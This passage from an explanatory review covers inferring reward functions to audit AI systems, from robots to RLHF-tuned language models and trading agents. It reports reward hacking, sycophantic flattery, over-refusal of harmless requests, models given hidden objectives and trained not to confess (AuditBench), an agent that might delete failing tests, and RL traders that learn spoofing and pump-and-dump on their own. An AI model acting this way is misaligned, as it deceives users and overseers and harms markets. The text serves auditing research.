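If the reward is a network without named features, the analyst cannot fill in the rows but can still compare totals. Wehner and colleagues do this with pairs of short trajectories that start in the same state. In their illustration, a car that drives straight on gets a reward of 4 and one that swerves towards the next lane gets 2, so a viewer might guess that the reward function penalises swerving. (The same approach could replay an accident with one circumstance changed.)

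Viewers would learn little from most alternatives, so the researchers' program searches for good ones. It builds each alternative one action at a time, trying many continuations and keeping the most promising. It favours pairs of similar trajectories whose rewards differ widely, and short, plausible alternatives that begin at an important decision and differ from those already shown.

Wehner and colleagues tested the method on a simulated burning building, where an agent rescues seven people and fights the fire. They used adversarial IRL to infer a reward from 1,000 runs, and produced 800 pairs of trajectories to explain it. A second neural network, standing in for a human reader, was trained on the pairs and predicted the rewards of new trajectories. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual rewards. It did much worse when trained on randomly generated pairs. The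 researchers think part of the difficulty was the inferred reward, which often gave different scores to situations that looked alike.

This result does not show that people would learn from the pairs, because a neural network, unlike a person, can weigh dozens of features at once. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of people working with AI agents, provides some separate evidence that people might, as it reports benefits from counterfactual explanations.

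In a dispute, both sides should be able to choose which alternatives are compared. A program that searches for large differences in reward will select the most dramatic cases, and an operator could select the most flattering ones. Both sides should also insist on complete routes with the same start and finish. Otherwise, potential shaping could make a robot seem to like playgrounds when a clip stops halfway across one.

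### What people learn from these explanations

Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah compared many ways of explaining a reward function to people in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). Stating the reward directly worked well however complex it was, but giving people complete or nearly complete information also increased their mental work. Participants found the task harder and understood less as the number of features rose. For complex rewards, summaries that grouped related features reduced the work and were the most effective approach after direct statement. A judge reviewing a reward function with four hundred weights would therefore probably do better with a summary that sorts them into a few groups.

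Understanding a reward can mean knowing what matters to the agent or knowing what it will do. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) analysed people's answers statistically and found that these are separate components of understanding. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) measured each with its own test.

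To test knowledge of the weights, they asked people to rank the features by importance. Each person's score was the number of pairwise rankings their order shared with the true order, divided by the number of distinct pairwise rankings found in either order. Suppose the robot's true order is main roads, playgrounds, minutes, and a parent answers main roads, minutes, playgrounds. The two orders share two pairwise rankings and reverse the third, which makes four distinct rankings, so the parent scores 2/4 = 0.5.

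To test whether people could apply the reward, they asked each person for the best route and calculated

1 − (*R*(best) − *R*(person's)) / (*R*(best) − *R*(worst))

If the best route scores −15, the worst scores −25 and the parent picks the one that scores −17, the result is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

The researchers first explained the rewards in a grid of 25 squares. Each explanation was a heat map that merged the squares into between one and eight regions. To draw the regions, a program looked for the summary that maximises

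*I*(reward; summary) − *b* × *I*(square; summary)

where *I* is mutual information and *b* sets the price of detail. The first term favours summaries that reveal the rewards, and the second favours simple ones. The researchers also included poor summaries, such as vertical strips that had nothing to do with the rewards, so that they could vary accuracy and detail separately.

The researchers analysed answers from 45 people. People did worse at both ranking features and choosing a route when the map was less accurate. On a grid with randomly placed rewards, the map's error had a correlation of −0.83 with the ranking score and −0.68 with the route score. More detailed maps took more mental work on that grid (a correlation of 0.53), but the link was weaker and not statistically significant on a second grid where the rewards changed smoothly. In another experiment, 45 people saw rewards attached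 to colours. Better summaries again helped them rank the features but made no significant difference to their routes, which the researchers attribute to the pictures being more complicated. So people may be able to describe a system's reward and still fail to predict its behaviour.

People also struggle to work out what is wrong with a reward by watching the system act. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people teach a robot arm to carry a mug. The arm had to keep the mug upright, stay close to the table and avoid both a laptop and a person, but its earlier lessons had neglected one of these aims. Each participant gave new demonstrations in three rounds. Before one round they received no guidance, before another they watched the robot perform the task, and before a third they read a sentence naming the feature that was uncertain in its learned reward.

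Only the sentence improved the reward learned afterwards, by an average of 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward got worse by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after participants watched the robot. The differences are small but statistically clear. Part of the gain depended on the learning program, which gave extra weight to the named feature because participants had been told about it. Reading the sentence did not significantly change their workload. The sentence always named the right feature, so the experiment did not test how people would have coped with a wrong one.

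Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, studied how a tester could detect a wrong reward. In one example, a self-driving car learns from drivers who stop for people walking dogs. Its training data contain no dogs on their own, so the car may have learned to stop for people and dogs only when they are together. The tester picks a familiar scene and asks how much each feature contributed to the reward. A low contribution from dogs shows that the car might not stop for a stray dog, even though the tester has never seen it fail to do so.

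If the explanation looks wrong, the program offers another that fits the same data, and the tester says which is closer to the intended reasoning. For a reward that is a weighted sum, each comparison between two random explanations halves the remaining possibilities on average, so seven comparisons remove about 99% of them. More driving data would not have had the same effect, because accuracy for rewards of this kind stopped improving after 128 trajectories. In a game about collecting coins, the reward inferred from data alone scored zero in new conditions, while every version that used feedback on explanations scored at least 28 out of 29.

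The choice of explanation method mattered. Saliency maps correctly identified dogs as important but did not show whether the car should stop for them, because they measure the strength of each feature's effect on the reward and not its direction. Mutual information has the same weakness.

These experiments involved no human testers. The feedback came from the intended reward, which a real tester might know only vaguely. Using the method for accountability raises another problem. Mahmud and colleagues want to repair the car's reward, so they are right to adjust it until the tester approves. An auditor who did the same to an inferred reward would describe the system as it ought to be. The auditor should instead report the tester's disapproval as a finding and leave the inferred reward unchanged.

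### Easy to follow or faithful

An explanation is intelligible if people can follow and use it, and faithful if it correctly describes the system. Sanneman and colleagues marked their participants' answers against the reward that the explanation described. This is the right way to test intelligibility, but a false explanation can pass the test. If an analyst tells the parents that the robot avoids playgrounds when it actually avoids kerbs, they can understand the explanation perfectly and will all predict that the robot goes round playgrounds.

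A program can test faithfulness without human participants. It computes what an agent with the inferred reward would do in situations that the analyst did not use for fitting, including playgrounds without kerbs, and compares each choice with the system's. Comparing overall scores is not enough, because two agents can behave differently and still earn the same score. For example, an agent trained on GRACE's reward for opening two doors may succeed every time without sharing the expert's aim.

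The analyst must also test the version of the reward that people will see. If the forum receives a tree, a summary or a set of contrasts, a good test result for the underlying reward network is little evidence that this version is accurate. This also matters for language models, where researchers have begun to present inferred objectives as plain sentences or as scorecards of features found by a sparse autoencoder (a tool that separates a network's internal activity into parts).

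In a combined test, one group of people would get the explanation and another only the log, and both would predict the system's next choices. The explanation helps if the first group predicts those choices more accurately. If the explanation doesn't help, the separate tests can show whether the analyst needs to express the reward more clearly or infer it again.

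## Recovering the training objective of a language model

An analyst could evaluate both of the delivery robot's routes, but no one could list every reply a language model might give to a question. Researchers have still applied IRL to language models. In most of their experiments, they train a model on a known reward and then try to recover that reward from the model's replies alone.

### Why the analyst needs two models

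*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual RLHF set-up, in which the prompt is the state and the whole reply is a single action. Because there is only one step, it needs no discount factor or model of the environment, both of which caused trouble in the robot's case. *Insights from the Inverse* describes a finer division, in which each token (a word or part of one) is an action and the text so far is the state. But its inferred reward still scores finished replies, so the practical difference is small.

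Replies from the tuned model alone reveal little about its tuning, because the model could do most of what it does, such as writing grammatical sentences, before it was tuned. Suppose a tuned chatbot that is shown a bad poem flatters the poet 30% of the time and is frank the other 70%. An analyst who saw only those figures and assumed Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the model values frankness. But if its baseline flattered poets only 10% of the time, the tuning has made flattery three times as common.

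Beigi and colleagues base their method on a formula for this comparison. If RLHF strikes the best possible balance between the reward and the penalty for moving away from the baseline, the tuned model *π* and the baseline *π*₀ are related by

*π*(*y* | *x*) = *π*₀(*y* | *x*) exp(*R*(*x*, *y*)/*κ*) / *Z*(*x*)

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the reply and *κ* the strength of the penalty, and *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

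*R*(*x*, *y*) = *κ* log(*π*(*y* | *x*)/*π*₀(*y* | *x*)) + *κ* log *Z*(*x*)

With *κ* = 1, the first term is log(0.3/0.1) = 1.10 for flattery and log(0.7/0.9) = −0.25 for frankness. The second term is the same for both replies, so the reward for flattery was 1.35 higher. Beigi and colleagues prove that such comparisons determine the reward except for an amount that can differ from prompt to prompt. An auditor can therefore compare the rewards for two replies to the poet, but cannot tell whether flattering a poet was rewarded more than flattering an investor.

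An auditor who could read both models' probabilities could calculate the log ratio for any reply, but the ratio would only measure how the model had changed. To explain the change, the auditor has to find out which features of a reply raise the ratio. The formula also leaves out anything the baseline model already did. If both models flattered the poet 80% of the time, the log ratio would be zero and the auditor would find no reward for flattery, although the chatbot would still flatter most poets.

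### Recovering a penalty for toxic text

*Insights from the Inverse* used RLHF to make two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, less toxic. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward. The study then paired harmless replies from each tuned model with toxic replies from its baseline to the same prompts. It fitted a reward that is a weighted sum of the numbers in the baseline's hidden representation of a text.

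Their fitting method adapts Abbeel and Ng's search for the widest margin. Let *d* be the score of the tuned model's reply minus the score of the baseline's. The program minimises a loss, which in its basic form is −*d* when *d* is positive and −2*d* when it is negative. If the tuned model's reply scores 3 and the baseline's scores 1, the loss is −2. If the scores are reversed, it is 4. In the main experiments, the researchers penalised wrong rankings more heavily, using a factor of 5 for the smaller model and 10 for the larger.

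The inferred rewards classified text as toxic or harmless with an accuracy of 84.15% for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. These figures measure agreement with the labels on the text, not with the reward used in training. By the end of fitting, both inferred rewards matched the labels slightly better than the training reward did. That is useful for building a toxicity filter but a problem for an auditor, because a reward that classifies text better than the training reward must differ from it.

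The smaller model's accuracy is also hard to reconcile with an appendix to the same paper, in which the inferred reward classified 99.2% of the harmless test sentences correctly but only 50% of the toxic ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, that gives an accuracy of about 75%. The researchers also tried editing sentences. When they removed an insult from a complaint about changes to a Wikipedia page, the training reward rose from 1.28 to 4.13 and the larger model's inferred reward from −8.74 to −2.27. The smaller model's inferred reward rose only from 1.37 to 1.39.

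They then trained the baselines again on the inferred rewards. For the smaller model, the original RLHF had cut the probability of a toxic reply from 12.4% to 6.7% on a standard set of prompts, and training on the inferred reward cut it to 6.2%. The test was undemanding for the larger model, because the original RLHF had only reduced the probability from 23.7% to 22.2%. Training on the inferred reward reduced it to 22.3%.

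The method's failure is easy to detect when RLHF has had little effect. In a separate run, RLHF barely changed the models' toxicity, and the reward inferred from the smaller model was right only 50% of the time. An auditor who got that result would know not to rely on the inferred reward.

Fitting the smaller model's reward took 60 passes through the data, and the researchers kept the reward function from each pass. Eight of the functions they examined classified text about equally well but gave very different scores. Some gave toxic text large negative scores, while others gave harmless text large positive ones. Part of this disagreement doesn't matter, since adding the same number to every score doesn't change behaviour. The researchers regard the variety as a strength because a practitioner can choose whichever reward suits the task, but an expert witness should not have that freedom.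 All 60 functions also came from one run with one set of features, so they probably understate how many different rewards would fit.

### Whether a narrower posterior is a better answer

Bou and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Insights from the Inverse*, replaced the single best reward with a posterior over rewards. In their audit, they estimate the posterior from pairs of replies, test where it can be trusted, and then use its average as the reward for training a fresh copy of the baseline.

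They model each pair with the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard way of turning scores into the probability that one item beats another:

P(tuned reply preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−*α* *θ* · Δ*φ*))

Here Δ*φ* is the difference between the two replies' features, *θ* contains the reward weights, and *α* is a fixed number that sets how sharply preferences follow scores. The features are averages of the model's own hidden states. Each weight has a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. The formula gives the same curve used earlier for the robot's chance of crossing a playground.

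Bou and colleagues divided their pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measured the posterior's spread by its log-determinant, which falls as the range of plausible weights narrows. For Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the log-determinant was −196 after a single round of inference and −897 after the five-round procedure. They call the steady fall direct evidence of reduced non-identifiability.

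The fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula guarantees it. For each weight, the updated variance satisfies

1/(new variance) = 1/(old variance) + Σ *α*²(Δ*φ*)² *p*(1 − *p*)

where the sum runs over the pairs, and *p*(1 − *p*) is averaged over the posterior, with *p* the modelled probability of the observed preference. No term in the sum can be negative. The variance therefore cannot rise, whatever the replies contain.

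Suppose a reward has a single feature, the number of swear words, and *α* and the starting variance are both 1. In each of 100 pairs, one reply has one more swear word than the other. If the tuned model swears less in 75 pairs and more in 25, the posterior variance falls to about 0.05. If it swears less in 50 and more in 50, the variance falls slightly further, to about 0.04, even though the pairs show no preference about swearing.

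The posterior would be just as narrow if the feature were the wrong one. Suppose the developers had rewarded short replies, which happen to contain fewer swear words. An analyst whose only feature was swearing would become increasingly certain that swearing was penalised. Bou and colleagues suggest that a widening posterior would be a sign of conflicting data or a poorly specified reward, but with their likelihood a correctly computed posterior never widens, so this sign would never appear.

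Another problem with comparing one round to five is that exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the same data arrive in five batches or all at once. The gap between −196 and −897 must therefore come from extra data or from the researchers' approximation of the posterior. The inferred reward distinguished the tuned model's reply from the baseline's with an accuracy of 0.760 after one round and 0.752 after five, although it became somewhat better at recognising toxic text on its own.

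The training test provides better evidence. When Bou and colleagues trained the baseline on the first-round reward, the result was reward hacking. The model avoided toxic words by writing incoherent text, such as the continuation "Edit. And". With rewards from the second round onwards, the model wrote fluent text and became about as non-toxic as one trained on the true reward. The later rewards were therefore better in a way that matters to users, which the width of the posterior could not have shown.

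The posterior's width also helps to judge individual replies. The researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts to test whether the audit could detect the affected replies. Uncertainty about the reward distinguished these replies from the others with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A toxicity classifier scored only 0.55 to 0.58. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.989 between uncertainty about a reply's reward and the reply's distance from the training data. This is less impressive because, when the reward is a weighted sum, both quantities are calculated from how unusual the reply's features are.

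The inferred reward scores a reply without reference to its prompt, and this restriction matters more for accountability than any of these figures. It is tolerable for toxicity, which is often visible in the reply itself. But whether a reply agrees with the user depends on what the user said, so this form of reward could not show that a company had rewarded its model for agreeing with users. When the researchers repeated the audit with a reward for helpfulness, which also depends on the prompt, accuracy was about 73% and hardly improved between a model with 1 billion parameters and one with 8 billion.

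### A scorecard for the inferred reward

Beigi and colleagues do let the reward depend on the prompt, and they use a neural network in place of a weighted sum. To train it, they show it one reply from the tuned model and four from the baseline, all to the same prompt. The network scores each reply, and the probability that it picks the tuned model's reply is

exp(*R*(tuned)) / (exp(*R*(tuned)) + Σ exp(*R*(baseline)))

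where the sum runs over the four baseline replies. If the tuned model's reply scores 2 and the others score 0, the probability is *e*²/(*e*² + 4) = 0.65. The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, so training pushes the tuned model's replies up and the baseline's down. *Z*(*x*) and the baseline's probabilities cancel out of the calculation. An auditor therefore needs only samples of text from both models, and not their internal probabilities.

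The researchers tuned Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on each of five published reward models and then tried to recover each one. They also trained a new model on the inferred reward and had GPT-4 compare its replies with those of the original tuned model. The last column of the table shows the results of this comparison, where 50% would mean that GPT-4 favoured neither model overall.

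| Reward model used in training | Rank correlation with inferred reward | Pairs ranked the same way | Win rate of retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 48.5% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 45.8% |

The paper's introduction gives a correlation of at least 0.89 for all configurations, but only one of the five reaches that figure. The results are still good, but they depend on a lot of data. In a separate test, the correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs of replies to 0.89 with 50,000, and adding more pairs after that made little difference.

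A correlation over all replies can hide errors among the highest-scoring ones, where reward hacking is most likely. Beigi and colleagues therefore compared the top tenth of replies under each reward and found that the two lists overlapped by 89% to 93%.

To make the network readable, they used a sparse autoencoder to split its last internal layer into features. In their scorecard, the reward for a reply is the sum *ω*₁*f*₁ + *ω*₂*f*₂ + … plus a constant, where *f*ᵢ is how strongly feature *i* is present and *ω*ᵢ is how much it adds to the reward per unit of strength. They look for features that contribute unusually much to the reward in known cases of reward hacking. Suppose that restating the question normally adds 0.2 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.25, but adds 0.8 on average in the hacked replies. That is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.25 = 2.4 standard deviations above normal, which exceeds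 their threshold of 2, so the program would flag it.

In a model that had learned to give long answers, the program flagged 22 features. GPT-4o proposed a label for each feature after reading the passages in which it was strongest, and the researchers sorted the features into four groups: eight for wordy elaboration, six for restatement, five for unnecessary caveats and three for padding with lists. In a model that refused too many harmless requests, the program flagged 19 features, including some for stock refusals and hedging. The researchers then used the flagged features to retrain the models, which in the best case cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%.

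Beigi and colleagues say the program found these patterns without being told what to look for, but it needed between about 100 and 500 hacked replies that somebody had already recognised and labelled. They acknowledge that this limits the method when nobody has anticipated the problem. OpenAI's testers had misgivings about ChatGPT's flattery before the launch, and could perhaps have supplied such examples. An outside auditor who did not already suspect a problem would have the scorecard but could not tell which entries were cause for concern.

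### Objectives in plain words

With more access, an auditor can search for objectives without labelled examples. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) uses copies of a model saved at several points during its tuning, along with the scores that the training reward gave to its replies, to try to identify what those scores were rewarding. This is not IRL in the strict sense, because the method uses the reward's output.

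Their program, Obj-Disco, builds up an explanation one objective at a time:

1. It finds prompts on which the objectives discovered so far predict the training reward badly.
2. A language model reads how the replies to those prompts changed during training and suggests objectives in words, such as "increase response length".
3. Another language model scores replies on each suggestion, and the program selects the one that most improves the prediction.
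4. The program keeps that objective only if several language models score it consistently and its average score follows a regular trend over training.

The researchers tested the discovered objectives by training new models on them. In every setting they tried, the new models earned more than 90% of the originals' true reward.

The researchers also used Obj-Disco to examine a published reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. In one run, it found three objectives: more specific practical advice (weight 0.35), longer replies (0.27), and greater "permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts" (0.08). It found an undesirable objective in 58.8% of 34 runs. The simpler method of asking a language model for all the objectives at once never found one.

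The small weight on permissiveness suggests that an explanation might omit it and still predict most of the reward, so a good fit is not enough for an audit. Four runs in ten found no such objective. The intermediate copies of the model also seem to matter. When Chen and colleagues used only the baseline and the final model, which is all that the IRL methods use, they found the undesirable objectives in one of four runs instead of three. Four runs are too few to establish much, but a regulator with the power to demand records should also ask for the intermediate copies.

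The objectives were plainly worded but not easy to recognise. Twenty participants saw sets of example replies and chose which of four objectives each set illustrated. They were right 39.9% of the time when Obj-Disco had selected the examples, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and 25.5% of the time when the examples were random.

### Weighing honesty against kindness

The baseline comparison is unavailable for most commercial models, because their makers do not publish the earlier versions. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* avoids the problem by starting from a theory of how people balance competing aims. A speaker has to tell a friend what they thought of the friend's cake. The theory gives each possible remark the value

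*ω*₁ × informativeness + *ω*₂ × kindness + *ω*₃ × impression

and assumes that the speaker is Boltzmann-rational. The last term covers how the speaker wants to come across. A further number, *φ*, describes the impression itself, from 0 for someone who wants to seem purely kind to 1 for someone who wants to seem purely informative.

The researchers tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that were current in early 2025. They told each model how many stars the speaker would give the cake and had it choose from eight remarks, such as "amazing" and "not amazing". They then estimated a posterior over the weights from these choices. Allowing a model to reason briefly before answering raised *φ* by about 0.23, meaning that the model presented itself as more informative. Further reasoning made no significant difference.

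When the researchers told the models to make people feel good, the weights shifted in the same direction in all three companies' models, and much more than they do in people given similar instructions. The models put a high weight on appearing kind but low weights on informing the listener and on actually pleasing them. The researchers had proposed this combination in advance as a sign of sycophancy. It is easier to ask a company to explain this combination than to explain a list of features from a hidden layer, and an outsider can detect it by asking the model multiple-choice questions.

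They also followed eight training runs, combining two base models with two sets of human or synthetic preferences and two training methods. Most of the change in the weights happened in the first quarter of training. The choice of base model appeared to affect the final weights more than the choice of preference data. If this holds more widely, a comparison with the baseline could miss much of what determines a model's values. For example, a company that tuned another firm's model could show that its own tuning added no reward for flattery, but its chatbot could still flatter users because of the base model.

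The researchers chose the values in advance, so if a model picks remarks for some other reason, the program will still divide its choices among informativeness, kindness and impression. On choices not used for fitting, the inferred weights gave half the average squared error of random weights (0.03 against 0.06), so they do capture something about how the models choose. But the experiment covers only eight fixed remarks about things such as cakes and poems. The researchers tried to extend it to remarks that the models wrote themselves but ran into technical difficulties.

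### Looking for a planted objective

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers already knew the reward they were looking for. They chose prompts and features to suit it, for example by collecting toxic prompts to recover a toxicity reward. Blind audits remove this advantage. Chen and colleagues recount that in 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked separate teams to find it with prompting and interpretability tools.

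Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, turned the exercise into a standard test. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two kinds of further training to stop the models from confessing. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. Another language model counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

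The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the target's internal activity did less well. One that steered the target towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

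Success varied widely around these averages, depending on the model's training and the type of behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents. It helped much less with models trained on example conversations, and the benefit largely disappeared when the researchers used the stronger training against confession. In ordinary conversation, the agent detected a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17.

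The 58% isn't comparable with the correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 that Beigi and colleagues report, so the difference doesn't show that IRL is the better method. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent had to discover which subject to ask about, whereas the IRL researchers started from the right subject and measured how well they could reconstruct the scores. None of the 13 sets of tools in AuditBench inferred a reward function, but the benchmark would be a good place to try this, since the original Llama model is available as a baseline.

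The main difficulty would probably be coverage. If a model shows a secret loyalty on one prompt in a thousand, a sample of 50,000 pairs will include about 50 examples of it, and a reward network could ignore them all with almost no loss of accuracy. An auditor could first use an agent to find suspicious subjects, then collect pairs of replies on those subjects to measure what the model favours and by how much. Even then, the result would only summarise the model's behaviour, because Sheshadri and colleagues instilled the behaviours by imitation and there is no original reward to recover.

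### Larger models and longer tasks

The IRL experiments on toxicity and reward hacking used models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. In the audits by Bou and colleagues, accuracy at recovering the toxicity preference rose slightly with size, from 75% at 1 billion parameters to 77% at 8 billion. This is mildly encouraging, but it is little evidence about the largest commercial systems, which are trained in different ways as well as at a larger scale. Each experimental model was trained on one reward in one stage. A commercial model may go through many stages with different rewards, as ChatGPT did, and a single inferred reward would blend them. To isolate the effect of the thumbs-up signal, an auditor would need a copy of the model from just before OpenAI introduced that signal.

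Length is a more basic obstacle. Bou and colleagues worked with replies of about 20 tokens. An AI agent that repairs software or manages a firm's purchases may take hundreds of actions, and comparing whole records makes the contrastive test too easy. Suppose the tuned model has a harmless habit, such as adding a short comment at each step, and each step multiplies the odds that the record came from the tuned model rather than the baseline by 1.1. Starting from even odds, 100 steps would raise them to nearly 14,000 to 1. A reward network could then identify the tuned model almost perfectly from its comments without learning anything about its goal.

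The two models would also soon be working in different situations. If the tuned agent finds a password in the third step and the baseline does not, the baseline's record won't show what it would have done with the password. An auditor could get round this by stopping the tuned agent partway through a task and having both models generate the next action from that point. The operator would have to provide a copy of the working environment that the auditor can restart.

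But in a task with many steps, the log ratio for a single action also reflects everything that follows, so it is not quite a reward. The same is true in adversarial IRL. If the tuned agent deletes a failing test more often than its baseline does, its training may have rewarded deleting tests or only a clean report at the end. To find out which, the auditor would have to give the agent a task in which deleting the test does not lead to a clean report.

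## Studies of trading algorithms, vehicles and clinical decisions

Researchers have inferred rewards from real records of trading, driving and medical decisions, but have had to find new ways to check the results. In most of the experiments on language models, researchers could compare the reward they inferred with the one they had used in training. A regulator studying a trading firm's orders, an accident investigator or a hospital reviewing its diagnoses has no known reward to use for comparison.

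### Recognising traders by their orders

The E-Mini S&P 500 is a futures contract on an index of large American companies, and computers place many of the orders for it. Yang, Paddrik and colleagues (2012), in *Behavior based learning in identifying High Frequency Trading strategies*, proposed describing each trader by the reward function most likely to have produced its orders, and tried this on simulated traders. Yang, Qiao and colleagues, in *Gaussian Process-Based Algorithmic Trading Strategy Identification*, then applied the idea to a month of real E-Mini records, which covered roughly 10,000 accounts a day and timed every order, change and cancellation to the millisecond. The researchers hoped to help regulators detect fraud and see how strategies would interact in a crisis.

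In their model, the state consists of five quantities, each low, neutral or high. Four measure the imbalance between buy and sell orders at different distances from the current price, and the fifth is the trader's own holdings. That makes 3⁵ = 243 states. A trader has 22 possible actions, such as placing or cancelling an order in one of ten price ranges.

The researchers compared Ng and Russell's linear method with a Bayesian one based on Gaussian processes, which assumes that similar states have similar rewards. The Bayesian method also accounts for traders who don't always act the same way in the same state, and works better for states that the trader never encountered.

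They inferred rewards from 80 samples of trading for each of the ten busiest accounts. For every pair of accounts, they trained a classifier on 60 samples from each and tested whether it could match the remaining 20 to the right account. Its accuracy was 96.5% with the Bayesian rewards and 60.4% with the linear ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures are probably slightly too high, because the samples appear to be two-hour windows that overlapped in pairs by an hour, so some of the same orders would have been in both the training and the test data.

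An account can be identified without knowing what its owner wants. Even a reward function that only restated how often each trader takes each action would probably identify accounts well. The model also leaves out prices and profits, so the inferred reward cannot represent a trader's desire to make money and is closer to a description of trading style.

Yang and colleagues also used the rewards to sort accounts into types. An existing rule based on trading volume and holdings had six classes, including high-frequency traders, intermediaries and "opportunistic" traders, but only four of the ten busiest accounts kept the same label throughout the month. Nobody had the true labels, so the researchers examined charts of each account's daily volume and closing position, and judged three of the ten to be opportunistic and the rest high-frequency. The Bayesian rewards identified the same three.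 The linear rewards and the old rule each missed one.

On a second group of ten accounts, both IRL methods agreed with the researchers' reading of every account, and the old rule disagreed on one. This test was fairer than the first because the researchers kept the same cut-off scores. But they judged the accounts themselves, from charts that showed much the same quantities as the old rule uses.

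The paper is evidence that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, was interested in IRL, but not that it relied on the method. The CFTC hosts the paper on its website, and one of the researchers had worked there and three had been contractors. They do not report that the CFTC ever used the method for surveillance or enforcement, and they state that their conclusions are not the Commission's.

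### When the reward is only profit

Even a perfectly inferred reward might not reveal market abuse. In spoofing, a trader who owns shares places bids without intending to fill them. Other traders see the apparent demand and raise their bids. The spoofer then sells at the higher price and cancels the original bids. Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, gave a simulated trader ready-made manipulative actions and studied when using them would be profitable. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, gave a reinforcement learning agent only ordinary actions, such as buying, selling, bidding slightly below the current price and cancelling. The agent, whose reward was its trading profit minus a small fee for each request to the exchange, discovered spoofing by itself.

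An analyst who correctly inferred that agent's reward would report that it rose with profit and fell with fees, which is true of most honest traders' rewards too. The agent's plan makes its conduct spoofing, and the sequence of orders shows that plan more directly than the reward does. American law also defines spoofing by the plan, as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel" before the order is filled. Byrd notes that the CFTC's guidance excludes reckless trading, so a firm whose agent learned to spoof by accident may not have broken the rule.

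IRL could still help to show whether the agent had been trained to avoid spoofing. Byrd trained a detector to recognise spoofing and used it to reduce the agent's reward. If the detector's output was 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, a profit of $100 counted as $10. The agent then avoided spoofing and still made money, though less than it could have made by spoofing. If an agent repeatedly passes up profitable chances to spoof, that suggests a penalty of this kind. If it takes every chance, the penalty must be small or absent, and a forum could ask the firm why.

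Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied a simpler scheme called pump and dump. In their simulated market, small trades move the price more per unit than large ones. Twenty purchases of one unit each raise the price almost 15 times as much as a single sale of twenty units lowers it. A trader can therefore profit by pushing the price up with small purchases and then selling everything at once, if trading costs are low enough.

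After 500 practice runs in a moderately volatile market, the learning agent made money and did better than a conventional program that was given the correct formula for price movements but had to estimate its parameters. The conventional program did better in a calm market, and neither succeeded in a very volatile one.

The experiment's design partly steered the learning agent towards this behaviour. The reward formula credited it at each step with the value of whatever it bought, and it had to finish with no holdings, which forced the final sale. When the researchers reversed the sign, the agent began by selling instead. But the formula included no term for manipulation, and a regulator who read it might see nothing wrong.

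### Drivers at a single moment

An accident investigator usually wants to know about one decision rather than a driver's habits over a month. In *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles*, Howard, Hawes and Kunze (2025) infer a separate set of reward weights for each manoeuvre. Standard IRL pools many decisions and assumes that the same reward drives them all. Howard and colleagues drop this assumption to capture momentary lapses of judgement.

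The data came from drones that filmed ordinary traffic in Germany, so the decision-makers were human drivers. For each manoeuvre, a program simulates other speeds and lanes that the driver could have chosen. It describes each outcome by features such as lane change, final speed, the gap to the vehicle in front and whether there was a collision.

One decision gives little information about a driver's priorities. The delivery robot's first trip, for example, showed only that its penalty for a crossing was at most 4 minutes. Howard and colleagues get a definite answer by assuming that the closer an alternative's outcome was to the real one, the more the driver would have liked it. They give each alternative a score of *e*^−*d*, where *d* is the distance between its outcome and the real one, and use linear regression to find the weights that best reproduce these scores.

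The researchers set the scale of *d* by hand. An alternative that differs from the real outcome only by one lane change has a distance of 1 and scores 0.37. One that differs only by following the car ahead one second more closely has a distance of 0.03 and scores 0.97. The inferred weight on keeping a safe gap therefore partly reflects the researchers' view of how much a second matters, and a driver's lawyer could reasonably dispute it.

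The program then uses the weights to explain how one vehicle affected another. Suppose a red car overtakes and a green car slows down. The program plans the green car's best move in the scene as it happened, and again in a simulated scene where the red car stayed in its lane. If the two plans differ enough, it concludes that the overtaking made the green car slow down. The weights supply the reason, for example that the green car's driver was putting safety first.

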